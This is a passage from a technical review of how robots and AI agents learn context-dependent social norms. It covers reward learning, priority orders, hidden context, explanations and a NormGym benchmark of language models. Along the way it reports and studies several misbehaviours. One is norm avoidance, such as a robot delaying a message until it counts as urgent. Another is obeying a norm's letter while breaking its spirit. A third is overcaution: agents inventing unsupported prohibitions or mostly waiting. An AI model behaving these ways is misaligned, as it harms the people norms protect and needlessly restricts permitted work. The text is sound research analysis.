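The average uses the learner's current predicted probabilities. The learner changes norm k's rewards so that the person's chosen action looks better relative to the alternatives, in proportion to the norm's weight in that context. If privacy has a weight of 0 in some context, the robot learns nothing about privacy from what people do there. Since a Q value includes later rewards, the learner also has to compute how a change in θ_k affects everything that may follow. It does this by repeating a calculation much like ordinary planning.

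For the parameters α of the activation function:

∇ log P(a | s, c) = β × sum over k of [Q_k(s, a) − average of Q_k over all actions] × ∇w_k(s, c)

The bracket measures how much better the person's action was than average under norm k. The learner shifts weight towards norms under which the action scores well.

Suppose the robot gives privacy and urgency equal weights, and β = 1. It then predicts that a family member with a private, urgent message will announce it with probability 0.16, pass it on quietly with probability 0.74 and wait with probability 0.10. Weighted by these probabilities, the average value of the actions is 0.44 under the privacy norm and 1.67 under the urgency norm. Announcing the message scores 3.44 below average on privacy and 1.33 above average on urgency, so if the person announces it, the robot shifts weight to urgency in contexts like this one. Telling the owner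 quietly scores slightly above average on both norms (by 0.56 and 0.33), so if the person does that, the weights barely change.

Fitting the rewards and weights together leaves some ambiguity because, within a single context, a norm with large rewards and a small weight can contribute exactly as much as one with small rewards and a large weight. Demonstrations from varied contexts reduce this ambiguity, but a designer still shouldn't treat an activation score as a measure of how strongly the community demands the norm.

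### How much work this saves

With |N| reward functions and |C| contexts, one round of planning takes about |N| × |S|² × |A| steps with separate norms, compared with (|S| × |C|)² × |A| steps if context is part of the state. Including context in the state therefore takes about |C|² / |N| times as many steps.

For example, a waiter robot might work on a floor of 15 by 15 squares with five guests, each of whom either needs service or doesn't. There are 225 positions, 32 contexts and six reward functions, one for each guest and one for the task. Including context in the state gives 7,200 states and about 51.8 million pairs of states to consider for each action. With separate norms, there are six times 225² pairs, or about 304,000. This reduces the computation per round by a factor of about 170. With ten guests, the factor would be about 95,000.

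This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the full model can also predict how the context will change, while the method of Guo and colleagues plans as if each norm's rewards will stay as they are. A learner that gave up prediction in the same way could make a separate plan for each of the 32 contexts, which would take only about five times as much computation as making six plans. With ten guests, the difference would still grow to a factor of about 93.

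Planning without predicting changes in context is a drawback whenever those changes follow a schedule. If guests are about to leave, a person would wait two minutes to deliver a private message, but a robot that plans this way can't account for the benefit of waiting.

### The party and the marathon

Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the cocktail party simulation, the agent has to cross a 15-by-15 floor to the kitchen. Guests begin to want drinks or snacks at random times. If any guests need service, the agent should go to the nearest of them. Otherwise, it should head for the kitchen without disturbing anyone. The activation network received each guest's status and distance from the agent, and the learner had 500 demonstrations of up to 40 steps each.

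In the marathon, a supply car follows a faster runner along a three-lane track 40 units long. The runner sometimes stops at a supply point for four time steps and sometimes runs past it. The car should reach the supply point while the runner is resting there, but stay away if the runner doesn't stop. This is harder because the runner moves and the chance to help is short. The learner again had 500 demonstrations. Guo and colleagues generated them with β = 15 but assumed β = 5 when learning, so the learner treated the expert as more error-prone than it was.

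During training, the agent's behaviour at the party came close to the expert's. In the marathon, it eventually helped as often as the expert did. The expert never interrupted the runner. The agent's rate of interrupting started at zero because it hardly approached anyone at first. The rate rose as the agent learned to approach, then fell to a low level once it could tell a resting runner from a passing one.

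Guo and colleagues also ran three standard inverse reinforcement learning methods (Bayesian, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood). With only one guest or supply point, all three learned to help every time, as did the new method. Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood did not learn to leave the runner alone, while the new method avoided interruptions throughout.

With five guests or supply points, those two methods took too long to run, so Guo and colleagues compared their own method only with the Bayesian one. Both methods succeeded at the party task. In the marathon task, the Bayesian method helped less often than theirs and never learned to distinguish helping from avoiding.

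The timings only partly support the argument about computing time. Run-time grew roughly linearly with the number of guests for the new method and exponentially for the other three. But the Bayesian method was faster at the sizes Guo and colleagues tested, because it used a more efficient planner. They expect their method to catch up with more guests.

Programs generated every demonstration in both experiments, including serving drinks at a party and deciding whether a runner wanted company. The results show that the method can recover a rule that its designers wrote, when the demonstrations follow that rule consistently and the network receives exactly the facts the rule depends on. In the party experiment, those facts were who needed service and how far away they were. A robot in a real home would have to learn from people who are inconsistent and sometimes rude, and work out which of hundreds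 of facts matter.

The "norms" were also tied to particular guests. Each guest had a reward function, so the learner acquired six separate preferences about positions in the room rather than one general rule about serving people who are thirsty. The agent would have no reward function for a new guest.

### When separate plans do not fit together

Splitting a problem into one plan per norm causes a subtler difficulty, because each Q_k gives the value of an action if the agent serves only norm k afterwards, while the real agent has to serve all of them. Suppose the owner is in the hallway, about to join guests in the living room. The robot can give the owner a message quietly now, which is worth 1 for privacy and 2 for urgency, or follow the owner in, after which it can only announce the message or wait. Following is worth 2 for privacy, since a robot that cared only about privacy would then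 wait, and 3 for urgency, since one that cared only about urgency would then announce. With equal weights, following scores 2.5 and telling the owner now scores 1.5, so the robot follows. Once inside, it can't both wait and announce, and the better of the two is worth 0.

Planning for the weighted rewards themselves would avoid this mistake. Guo and colleagues formally define their model this way, but their gradients add up the values of separate plans, as in the calculation above. Using separate plans also accounts for much of the saving in computation, since planning for the weighted rewards would require a new plan whenever the weights changed.

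Krishnamoorthy and colleagues ran into a related problem. An agent that switches plans when the active norms change can get trapped between two neighbouring states, because each state's plan sends it to the other. Their agent checks for such loops and, when it finds one, switches to a plan that includes all the norms involved. In one traffic run without such a loop, it still drove towards a highway whose one-way rule its current plan didn't cover, and had to turn back. Such detours may explain why it earned slightly less reward than an agent with the full model.

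Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, offer a more systematic repair. In their model, context sets a strict order of priorities instead of weights. A car puts pedestrian safety first in a busy city and travel time first on a highway. Lower priorities matter only for choosing between actions that are equally good for the higher ones. The program makes a plan for each context as if that context held everywhere, then takes each state's action from the plan for that state's context. It then checks whether the agent can reach its goal from every state. If not, the program revises the plans for the least important contexts first and changes more important ones only if the problem persists.

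They tested this in three simulated tasks. The figures show how often the agent reached its goal:

| Version | Underwater sampling | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts known, no repair | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| Contexts known, with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contexts learned, with repair | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

Only the last row involves learning from demonstrations. The program was given the possible contexts, their priorities and their rewards, and used ten demonstrations to infer which context applied in each state. The expert was also simulated here. The taxi's results also varied widely between runs, so mistakes about the context could seriously hurt performance even with most of the problem solved in advance. In a warehouse test with a real wheeled robot, the version without the repair never reached its goal.

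Strict priorities suit some norms better than weights do, because they prevent many small conveniences from outweighing a serious prohibition. But they also rule out compromise. With privacy first, the message robot waits, because waiting scores 2 for privacy and telling the owner quietly scores only 1. A designer could relax the rule by accepting any action within 1 point of the best score for the top priority. Both actions would then be acceptable for privacy, and the robot would tell the owner quietly because that scores higher for urgency. It would make the same choice with urgency first.

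### When the robot can change the context

Guo and colleagues assume that the agent's actions do not affect the context. This is reasonable for weather or a stranger's mood, but much less so for privacy, which depends on who is in the room. The assumption is doubtful even in the party example if handing a guest a drink ends that guest's need for one.

Suppose the owner is sitting with guests when a private, urgent message arrives. With equal weights, telling the owner quietly is worth 1.5. The robot could instead ask the owner to come to the study, where the privacy norm doesn't apply because nobody else can hear. Speaking aloud there is worth 3 under the urgency norm. If the delay from the walk subtracts 0.5, this plan is worth 2.5 and is the better one. But a robot that expects the weights to stay equal calculates that the best it can get in the study is 1.5, or 1 after the delay, so it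 stays where it is and whispers.

The assumption also distorts what the robot learns. If family members regularly take the owner aside into the study, the robot can't explain this by the privacy they gain. It may treat the walk there as noise, or conclude that being in the study is good in itself when there are guests, and go there without the owner.

The likelihood formula can still hold without the assumption. The factor p(c_t) would become the probability of the context given the previous state, context and action, but it would still drop out because it contains none of the parameters the robot is learning. The planning behind the Q values would fail, though, unless it included future contexts. A sensible compromise is to move into the state only the context features that the robot can influence. If it can influence one yes-or-no feature out of ten, such as whether anyone else can hear,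 the number of states doubles and the planning work for each norm quadruples. Moving all ten would multiply that work by about a million.

But a robot that can foresee how its actions change the context can also exploit those changes. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses the term norm avoidance for formally respecting a norm while getting around its purpose, for example by bringing about an exception. During COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs partly because walking a dog was a permitted reason to go out. In a simulated example, a Pac-Man character must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange one next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the character has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

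The message robot could do something similar. Suppose the household allows it to announce only urgent messages, and announcing is less work than finding the owner. The robot could then hold back an ordinary message until it became urgent.

Alcaraz proposes a test for whether an agent is responsible for an exception that switches a norm off. The agent learns how likely each action is to lead to such an exception, and it is responsible if it picks an action that makes the exception more likely than some other available action would. One of the proposed agents then follows a strict order of priorities. It first avoids open violations, then avoids doing what a norm forbids if it was responsible for switching that norm off, and only then seeks reward. This would discourage the robot from holding the message back, since delivering it at once would have kept the norm in force.

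The test on its own would also discourage the robot from leading the owner to the study, because a norm against speaking private messages aloud stops applying there and the robot could have whispered instead. Yet taking the owner aside serves the norm's purpose, since the guests still hear nothing. A designer can avoid this problem by defining the norm by the harm it prevents. If the norm is "don't let guests overhear private messages", speaking in the study complies with it and needs no exception. The robot would have to learn this wording from the household or infer it, and a handful of demonstrations of people whispering would fit either wording.

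The assumption of Guo and colleagues has an advantage here, because an agent that can't foresee how it will affect the context won't plan to change the context so that norms stop applying.

### Context that changes how much a feature matters

Instead of giving each norm a reward function, a learner can keep one list of features and let context change the importance of each. Belogolovsky and colleagues do this with a table of numbers W that converts a context into feature weights:

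R(s) = c · W · f(s)

Their demonstrations include the recorded decisions of physicians treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure make up the state, and facts such as age and weight make up the context. The method generalised to contexts missing from its training data better than a program that copied the experts' actions directly. So context-dependent rewards can be learned from the decisions of real people, although good treatment depends more on medical skill than on what a community demands.

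Belogolovsky and colleagues prove their theoretical results for this linear form. If privacy and urgency are separate context features, the linear form assumes their effects on the reward add up, but in the message robot's household they don't. The paper's experiments show that the method also works with a neural network in place of the table, which avoids this assumption.

Calibrated features, a method from 2025, separates the effects of context from a person's priorities. A cook may always put safety before speed, but the distance between a robot's hand and the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The reward is:

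reward = sum over features of (the person's weight × the feature's calibrated value in this context)

The robot learns the calibrated values first. It shows the person two situations, which may differ in context, and asks which does better on a single feature, such as distance from the stove, given its context. The person can also call them equal. Because each question covers only one feature, the answer doesn't depend on how the person weighs safety against speed. The robot fits a small neural network to these answers using the noisy-choice rule, then learns the weights from a few comparisons of whole situations. The method learns only from people's answers, so it complements learning from demonstrations.

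For the message robot, the features could be exposure and delay. Say that exposure is 1 for announcing, 0.1 for telling the owner quietly and 0 for waiting, and delay is 0, 0.2 and 1. Exposure counts only if the message is private and delay only if it is urgent. With weights of −2 for exposure and −3 for delay, the rewards are:

| Context | Announce aloud | Tell the owner quietly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
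| Not private, urgent | 0 | −0.6 | −3 |
| Private, not urgent | −2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Private, urgent | −2 | −0.8 | −3 |

Two weights are enough to pick the household's favoured action in all three contexts. (When the message is neither private nor urgent, every action scores 0, so the robot would need another feature, such as the nuisance of being interrupted.) If the robot later took on a different job, such as reading out the calendar, it could reuse what it had learned about exposure and would need only new weights.

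The researchers who developed the method tested it on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Context included the block's weight, how full the cup was, how sharp the utensil was and how hot the stove was. After learning the calibrated values, the robot had to learn ten new reward functions from five or ten comparisons each. The table shows how often it then correctly predicted which of two situations a simulated person would prefer, when context affected all three features:

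| Object | Calibrated features, 5 comparisons | Best alternative, 5 comparisons | Calibrated features, 10 comparisons | Best alternative, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The alternatives learned the effects of context and people's priorities together, from comparisons of whole situations. The largest gap, 14.9 percentage points, came when context affected only the stove feature. The researchers also report that their method reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the comparisons. That count excludes the 100 to 300 comparisons that both kinds of learner received beforehand.

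The simulated people had preferences of exactly the form the method assumes, with fixed weights on calibrated features. This gave the method an advantage it might not have with real people, whose priorities may change in an emergency. Each feature also depended on only one element of context. The method allows a feature to depend on more than one, which a household would need if, for instance, people minded exposure less when a message was urgent.

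Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to keep its hand from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. Each person answered 100 questions per feature and rated how well the resulting models captured their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the uncalibrated feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. So about 50 answers captured most of what people wanted. This is encouraging because the researchers expected even 100 questions to take only eight to ten minutes. But participants judged coloured maps of the learned values rather than the behaviour of a moving robot.

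The twelve participants also disagreed about how context should matter. Only six described the same general preference for utensils, and seven did for the stove. One wanted the hand kept out of a fixed circle around the stove regardless of context. A calibrated feature can therefore be reused across one person's tasks, but it may not suit the rest of the household.

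## What demonstrations leave out, and what reactions and reasons add

Fitting a reward function to demonstrations works only if the robot can observe the facts that people respond to. Often it can't. The person who takes a phone call may be the only one who knows that it was urgent. Suppose the message robot watches its household deal with messages that aren't private, and family members follow the noisy-choice rule with β = 1. Half of the messages are urgent, but the robot can't tell which:

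| | Announce aloud | Tell the owner quietly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Other messages | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| What the robot sees | 48% | 18% | 33% |

Announcing is the most common action overall, so a robot that copies the most common action will announce every message. But when nothing is urgent, the household rates announcing at 0 and waiting at 2.

A robot that chose actions at random in the same proportions as the family, announcing 48 per cent of the time, would get an average rating of 0.74, which is worse than the 1.5 it would get by always announcing. The family members, who know the context, average 2.16.

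If urgent messages become rarer, waiting may become the better default, but the robot can't learn from its records when to switch. A household that ignores urgency and values announcing at 0.98, waiting at 0.61 and telling the owner quietly at 0 for every message would produce the same records. If urgent messages stopped coming, the robot's household would announce 9 per cent of its messages and the other would still announce 48 per cent. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that if the reward depends on a hidden context whose frequency changes after the demonstrations, the demonstrations alone can't identify the right behaviour.

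A missing fact does no harm if the learner can use something visible in its place. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a learner has only visual records of driving, so it can't hear car horns, but it can still copy the driver perfectly from the other information it has. The message robot might similarly learn to recognise urgent messages by how fast people come downstairs.

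Asking people for their opinions may not solve the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes an AI system that can't see its users' incomes, even though their feedback depends on income. The system therefore learns one ranking of answers that blends the preferences of richer and poorer users. Criado and Such similarly criticise programs that copy the majority's public behaviour for ignoring differences between social contexts and between relationships.

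Sometimes the demonstrator doesn't notice the hidden fact either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this case separately because such facts can create misleading correlations. For example, a humming fan might wake the baby and make people raise their voices without realising it. A robot that can't hear the fan could conclude that people should speak loudly when the baby is awake.

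### Working back from the action to the context

A robot that already knows the norm can use people's actions to infer the context. Suppose it has the household's ratings and hears someone announce a message that isn't private. If half of such messages are urgent:

P(urgent | announced) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.91

If the person had waited instead, the probability would be only 0.3 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. If one message in ten is urgent, hearing an announcement raises the probability to 52 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify waking anyone.

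The robot can't learn both the norm and the context from the same announcement alone. Someone might have announced the message because it was urgent, or because the household likes announcements. If people labelled a few messages as urgent or not, the robot could learn the norm from those first and then use it to infer whether the other messages were urgent.

A longer record also helps. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the history of a demonstration to infer facts that only the expert could see, and learns behaviour that depends on that history. But a robot must distinguish its own actions from those of the people it learns from. If it announces a trivial reminder by mistake and then treats that announcement as a family member's, it becomes 91 per cent confident that the reminder is urgent and announces it again.

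This may help explain a result in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). Learners that practise the task themselves and use the history of the task so far can eventually perform about as well as the expert, provided that the history reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. Learners trained only on recordings of the expert struggle to reach that level, because the recordings don't show the consequences of the learners' own mistakes.

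### Actions that nobody demonstrates

Prohibitions are hard to learn from demonstrations even when the robot can see the whole context. With β = 1, a family member announces a private, non-urgent message 1.6 per cent of the time, so there is a 45 per cent chance that nobody announces any of 50 such messages. A perfectly behaved family would never announce one. If the robot never sees the action, it also sees no reaction to it, and it can't tell whether people avoid the action because it is forbidden, because it is pointless, or because they haven't thought of it.

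If people had a reason to do something but didn't, that is informative. Suppose family members could deliver messages faster by cutting through the guest room, but they walk round by the hall and lose 1 point for the extra time and effort. Without a norm, the noisy-choice rule predicts that they would take the long way 27 per cent of the time. If a norm added a 3-point penalty for cutting through, they would take the long way 88 per cent of the time. A robot that initially considered both explanations equally likely would be 91 per cent confident in the norm after seeing two people take the long way.

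The inference is much weaker when the forbidden action is unattractive anyway. If the guest room route were 3 points worse even without a norm, two people avoiding it would raise the robot's confidence in the norm only from 50 to 52 per cent. Most people don't want to read their guests' letters, so watching them leave the letters alone teaches the robot almost nothing about whether a norm forbids reading them.

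Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies this reasoning systematically, by looking for constraints that would explain why experts pass up rewarding actions. It still can't cover things that only the robot can do. No family member has ever been able to play a message through every speaker in the house at once, so none of them can demonstrate refraining from it.

### Telling a norm from a habit

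Watching what people do also doesn't show whether they demand it of each other. Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2009), in *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, define norms as commands that agents recognise as such and reason about, and reject the view that norms are simply regular behaviour. Demski says in *Learning Normativity* that behaviour contains a lot of information about norms but isn't enough to learn them from.

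Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people infer norms from others' behavior. In their example, someone in an unfamiliar cafeteria sees a diner carry a tray across the room to a return station. The diner may like returning trays, or there may be a norm. In their account, each person has their own desires, but everyone in the same social context shares the norm. An observer can therefore combine observations of several people as evidence for a norm, while one person's desire is little evidence of another's.

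This distinguishes a norm from a personal quirk, but a popular habit is harder to rule out. Suppose 80 per cent of diners would return their trays under a norm, and 80 per cent would also do so if they merely liked a tidy room. An observer couldn't tell these explanations apart by counting returned trays. But suppose also that when a diner leaves a tray on the table, a bystander would object half the time if there were a norm and 5 per cent of the time if there weren't. If the observer initially thinks a norm is 50 per cent likely, an objection raises that to 91 per cent. Silence lowers it only to 34 per cent, because people often let violations pass.

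Tan and Ong gave 200 Americans two illustrated stories to test whether people reason like this. In one, Bailey leaves a tray behind in a restaurant, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and that each character wanted the outcome. In both stories, participants believed less strongly in the norm after seeing the violation, and more strongly again after seeing someone object.

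The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of several models. They fitted the models using other participants' estimates, such as how likely someone is to litter if a norm forbids it. The table shows the correlations:

| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms shape desires and also affect actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions, but desires are independent of norms | 0.974 | 0.887 |
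| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The litter story supports the first model, but in the tray story a model without any norms did equally well. Other answers support the first model more clearly. Participants thought a norm would make people more likely to want to comply, and also more likely to comply regardless of what they wanted. But these norms were familiar, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would recognise an unfamiliar one.

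### The spirit of a norm

A learner that has correctly identified a norm may still apply it too literally. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (*AI Magazine*, 2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning are not enough to capture it in real-time interaction with people. They propose combining these methods with common-sense inference.

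Suppose the household has taught the message robot not to announce private messages in front of guests, so it displays them on the living-room screen instead. It has followed the instruction, but the guests have still learned the owner's test results. The demonstrations didn't cover the screen, because family members deliver messages by speaking.

Defenders of reward learning can reply that the robot learned a reward for the wrong thing. If the reward depended on what guests find out, the screen would score as badly as the announcement. This is a good reply to the claim that a reward function can't represent the spirit of a norm. But whispering fits both a rule about loudness and a rule about what guests find out. To tell which rule is right, the robot still needs common-sense knowledge about why people whisper, or a case where the two rules give different results.

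Another objection, from *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, is that agents without explicit norms represent only choices of action, so they can't represent a conflict between norms or give a genuine explanation of why they acted as they did. The objection applies to a learner with a single reward function, but less clearly to one that learns a separate reward function for each norm. If the message robot learned separate reward functions for privacy and urgency, it could report which action each one favoured, but it couldn't explain what the privacy norm is for.

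Newer methods also allow for exceptions. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine exploration with imitation of an expert to learn norms as readable constraints that allow exceptions. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a system that treats each norm as a separate objective in reinforcement learning. The system builds on an earlier version that could already handle exceptions and obligations that arise after a violation, such as apologising, but needed trial and error to set the penalties and retraining whenever the norms changed.

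Arnold and Scheutz are right about learners that only copy actions or attach penalties to them, but their argument doesn't rule out all reward learning. The harder problem is finding evidence, because well-behaved people rarely produce cases in which the letter and spirit of a norm diverge. When they do, an onlooker may need to hear their reasons to understand what happened.

### Explaining a ringing phone

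Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018) built such reasons into a simulation in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*. In their framework, Poros, software agents act for people and give their reasons when they break a norm. In their example, an agent decides whether to let its owner's phone ring. If the phone rings in a meeting, the other people there may frown. If they learn that the owner's sick father was calling, they may excuse it and learn that the norm against taking calls in meetings has an exception.

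Each interaction has four steps:

1. The owner's agent looks at its history of past calls and picks the action, ringing or staying silent, that it expects to be best for the owner, the caller and the people nearby.
2. It reveals context that the others can't see. People nearby learn who called and whether it was urgent, and the caller learns where the owner is and who else is there.
3. The agents of the caller and the people nearby each work out what they would have done in that context, and sanction the owner's agent accordingly.
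4. All of them record the context, the action and the sanctions, and use these records in later decisions.

The simulated agents move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. They start with simple norms for places, such as ignoring calls in meetings, and for callers, such as answering urgent calls from family. These norms can conflict. For an urgent family call in a meeting, the payoffs are:

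| Action | Owner | Caller | Person nearby, no explanation | Person nearby, accepts the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ignore | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With one person nearby, answering earns a total of 1 point without an explanation and 3 points with an explanation. The explanation also widens the gap between answering and ignoring from 1.5 points to 5.5, which makes the exception easier to learn.

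Ajmeri and colleagues compared Poros agents with agents that always follow the initial norms, tossing a coin when they conflict, and with agents that learn from sanctions but offer no explanations. They ran societies of 250 and 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps. Social experience combines the payoffs to everyone involved in a call, and social cohesion is the share of agents that see an action as complying with the norms. These are the results for a large, densely connected society that weighs everyone's payoffs equally:

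| Agents | Social experience | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norms | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Learning from sanctions | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| Sanctions and explanations (Poros) | 2.19 | 83.2% |

The results were similar in smaller and sparser societies, and in one where agents gave most weight to their own payoffs. When agents gave extra weight to the people nearby, they ignored calls they should have answered, and average experience was negative without explanations (−0.33) and with them (−0.14).

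Some of Poros's advantage comes from the scoring. A person nearby who accepts the explanation gains 1 point from a ringing phone instead of losing 1, although the phone is equally loud. This scoring rests on the assumption that a good reason turns annoyance into approval, but real people might forgive the interruption and still dislike it.

Poros agents also always reveal the context truthfully. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge the threat to privacy and suggest studying white lies, such as a father saying that his son is in hospital rather than in drug rehabilitation. The message robot can often avoid the problem by revealing only the feature that justifies its action. For example, it can explain why it interrupted dinner by saying "Sorry, this is urgent", without telling the guests about the test results.

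A robot that is watching can use the same few words to tell which messages were urgent, so it can learn separately what people do when a message is urgent and when it isn't.

### A newcomer among fifty arbitrary norms

Poros agents start out knowing most of their society's norms, but a newcomer may have to learn them from scratch. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that AI systems should adapt to the changing norms of human groups, and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. *NormGym*, the benchmark that Hadfield, Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether AI agents can do this. It uses arbitrary norms so that a language model can't succeed by relying on what it learned about ordinary manners in training.

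The newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents in shirts of three colours. It has a simple task, such as taking a seat and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everyone:

| Type of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must form a zigzag |
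| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own exit |

Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking the norm, but when one does, a red X that everyone can see marks it for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the others ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from. After each step, a language model records a guess at the norm and a confidence level. Li and colleagues then freeze this estimate and test the newcomer three times in the café and three times in a different place, such as a bank or a library. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success requires completing both goals without a violation, so the newcomer can't succeed by standing still.

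| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempts | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm roughly doubled its joint success in the café, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those tested, and these may do better.

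Li and colleagues' human figure counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The figure shows that people can solve most of the problems, which was its purpose, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

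The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule, but dropped the rule only after it was punished for a move of its own. Because *NormGym* punishes every violation immediately and publicly, one of those unpunished moves should have been enough to rule it out. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both watching and their own violations.

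A home robot that didn't learn from others would have to offend people to discover each norm. But any home robot would also need more than one unpunished violation as evidence before rejecting a norm. If people object to only one violation in ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that they will let 20 in a row pass.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol confuses norms with habits. They took eight norms on which it had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. Nobody punished agents for departing from the habit. The model still succeeded every time on six, but did worse on the other two, which forbade particular doors. In one of those cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

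The models' beliefs also contained many rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were unsupported additions, and another 29 per cent only repeated its task instructions. In one case, it correctly described a bent queue but added areas that agents must avoid. Such prohibitions may not affect the score, but they would needlessly restrict a household robot.

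Simpler learners learned very little from penalties alone. Li and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program separately on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed all its task goals in the café but had a joint success of only 6.7 per cent. With penalties, its joint success rose only to 8 per cent, and its task success fell to 10.7 per cent. The version trained with penalties waited on 55 per cent of its steps, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited.

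Further training of a small, 4-billion-parameter language model also had limited success. Li and colleagues trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It did best when taught both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves were violations. Its accuracy rose from 26 to 57 per cent at choosing actions for the new norms, and from 53 to 84 per cent at judging violations. But in the full test, joint success rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more.

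*NormGym* leaves out much of what makes real norms difficult. Its norms never change, and its sanctions are never mistaken, delayed or missing. Because the norms are arbitrary, they have no purpose that an agent could use to work out exceptions. A model could therefore score 100 per cent and still break a real norm, for example by putting the owner's test results on the living-room screen.

### Learning from failures as well as successes

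*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) is a study of norms in a situation where people have only seconds to react. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, both approaching the same crossing. Each started with 50 points, lost points by changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. If they collided, both lost their points, and the driver received −100 and the pedestrian −150. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between pairs drawn from 96 participants.

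They then compared games that went well with games that went badly, including collisions, and identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will cross first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the three possible outcomes, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the predicted probability of each. If all three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58, and if their probabilities are 90, 8 and 2 per cent, it is 0.54.
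- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority while the other yields. Each player's behaviour gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player whose position and speed give them an advantage usually goes first.

The researchers added these principles to a language model's instructions. Because language models are too slow to play in real time, the researchers trained a small, fast program to imitate the model's decisions and had it play against people. The players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with instructions that only described the game, and 43 per cent higher than when two people played each other. The human partners also scored higher on average than with any of the other instructions tested.

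Most of the fourfold gain over the basic instructions came from caution, which didn't require the three principles. A program based on a simpler instruction, to prioritise avoiding collisions over crossing first, scored only about 11 per cent less in total. The principles also let the program be careful without always giving way.

Yang and colleagues also trained programs to copy the human players directly. In simulated games, none did as well as the program that used the three principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its training data had no examples of players recovering when both speed up. Prohibitions pose a similar problem, since flawless demonstrations contain no mistakes to learn from.

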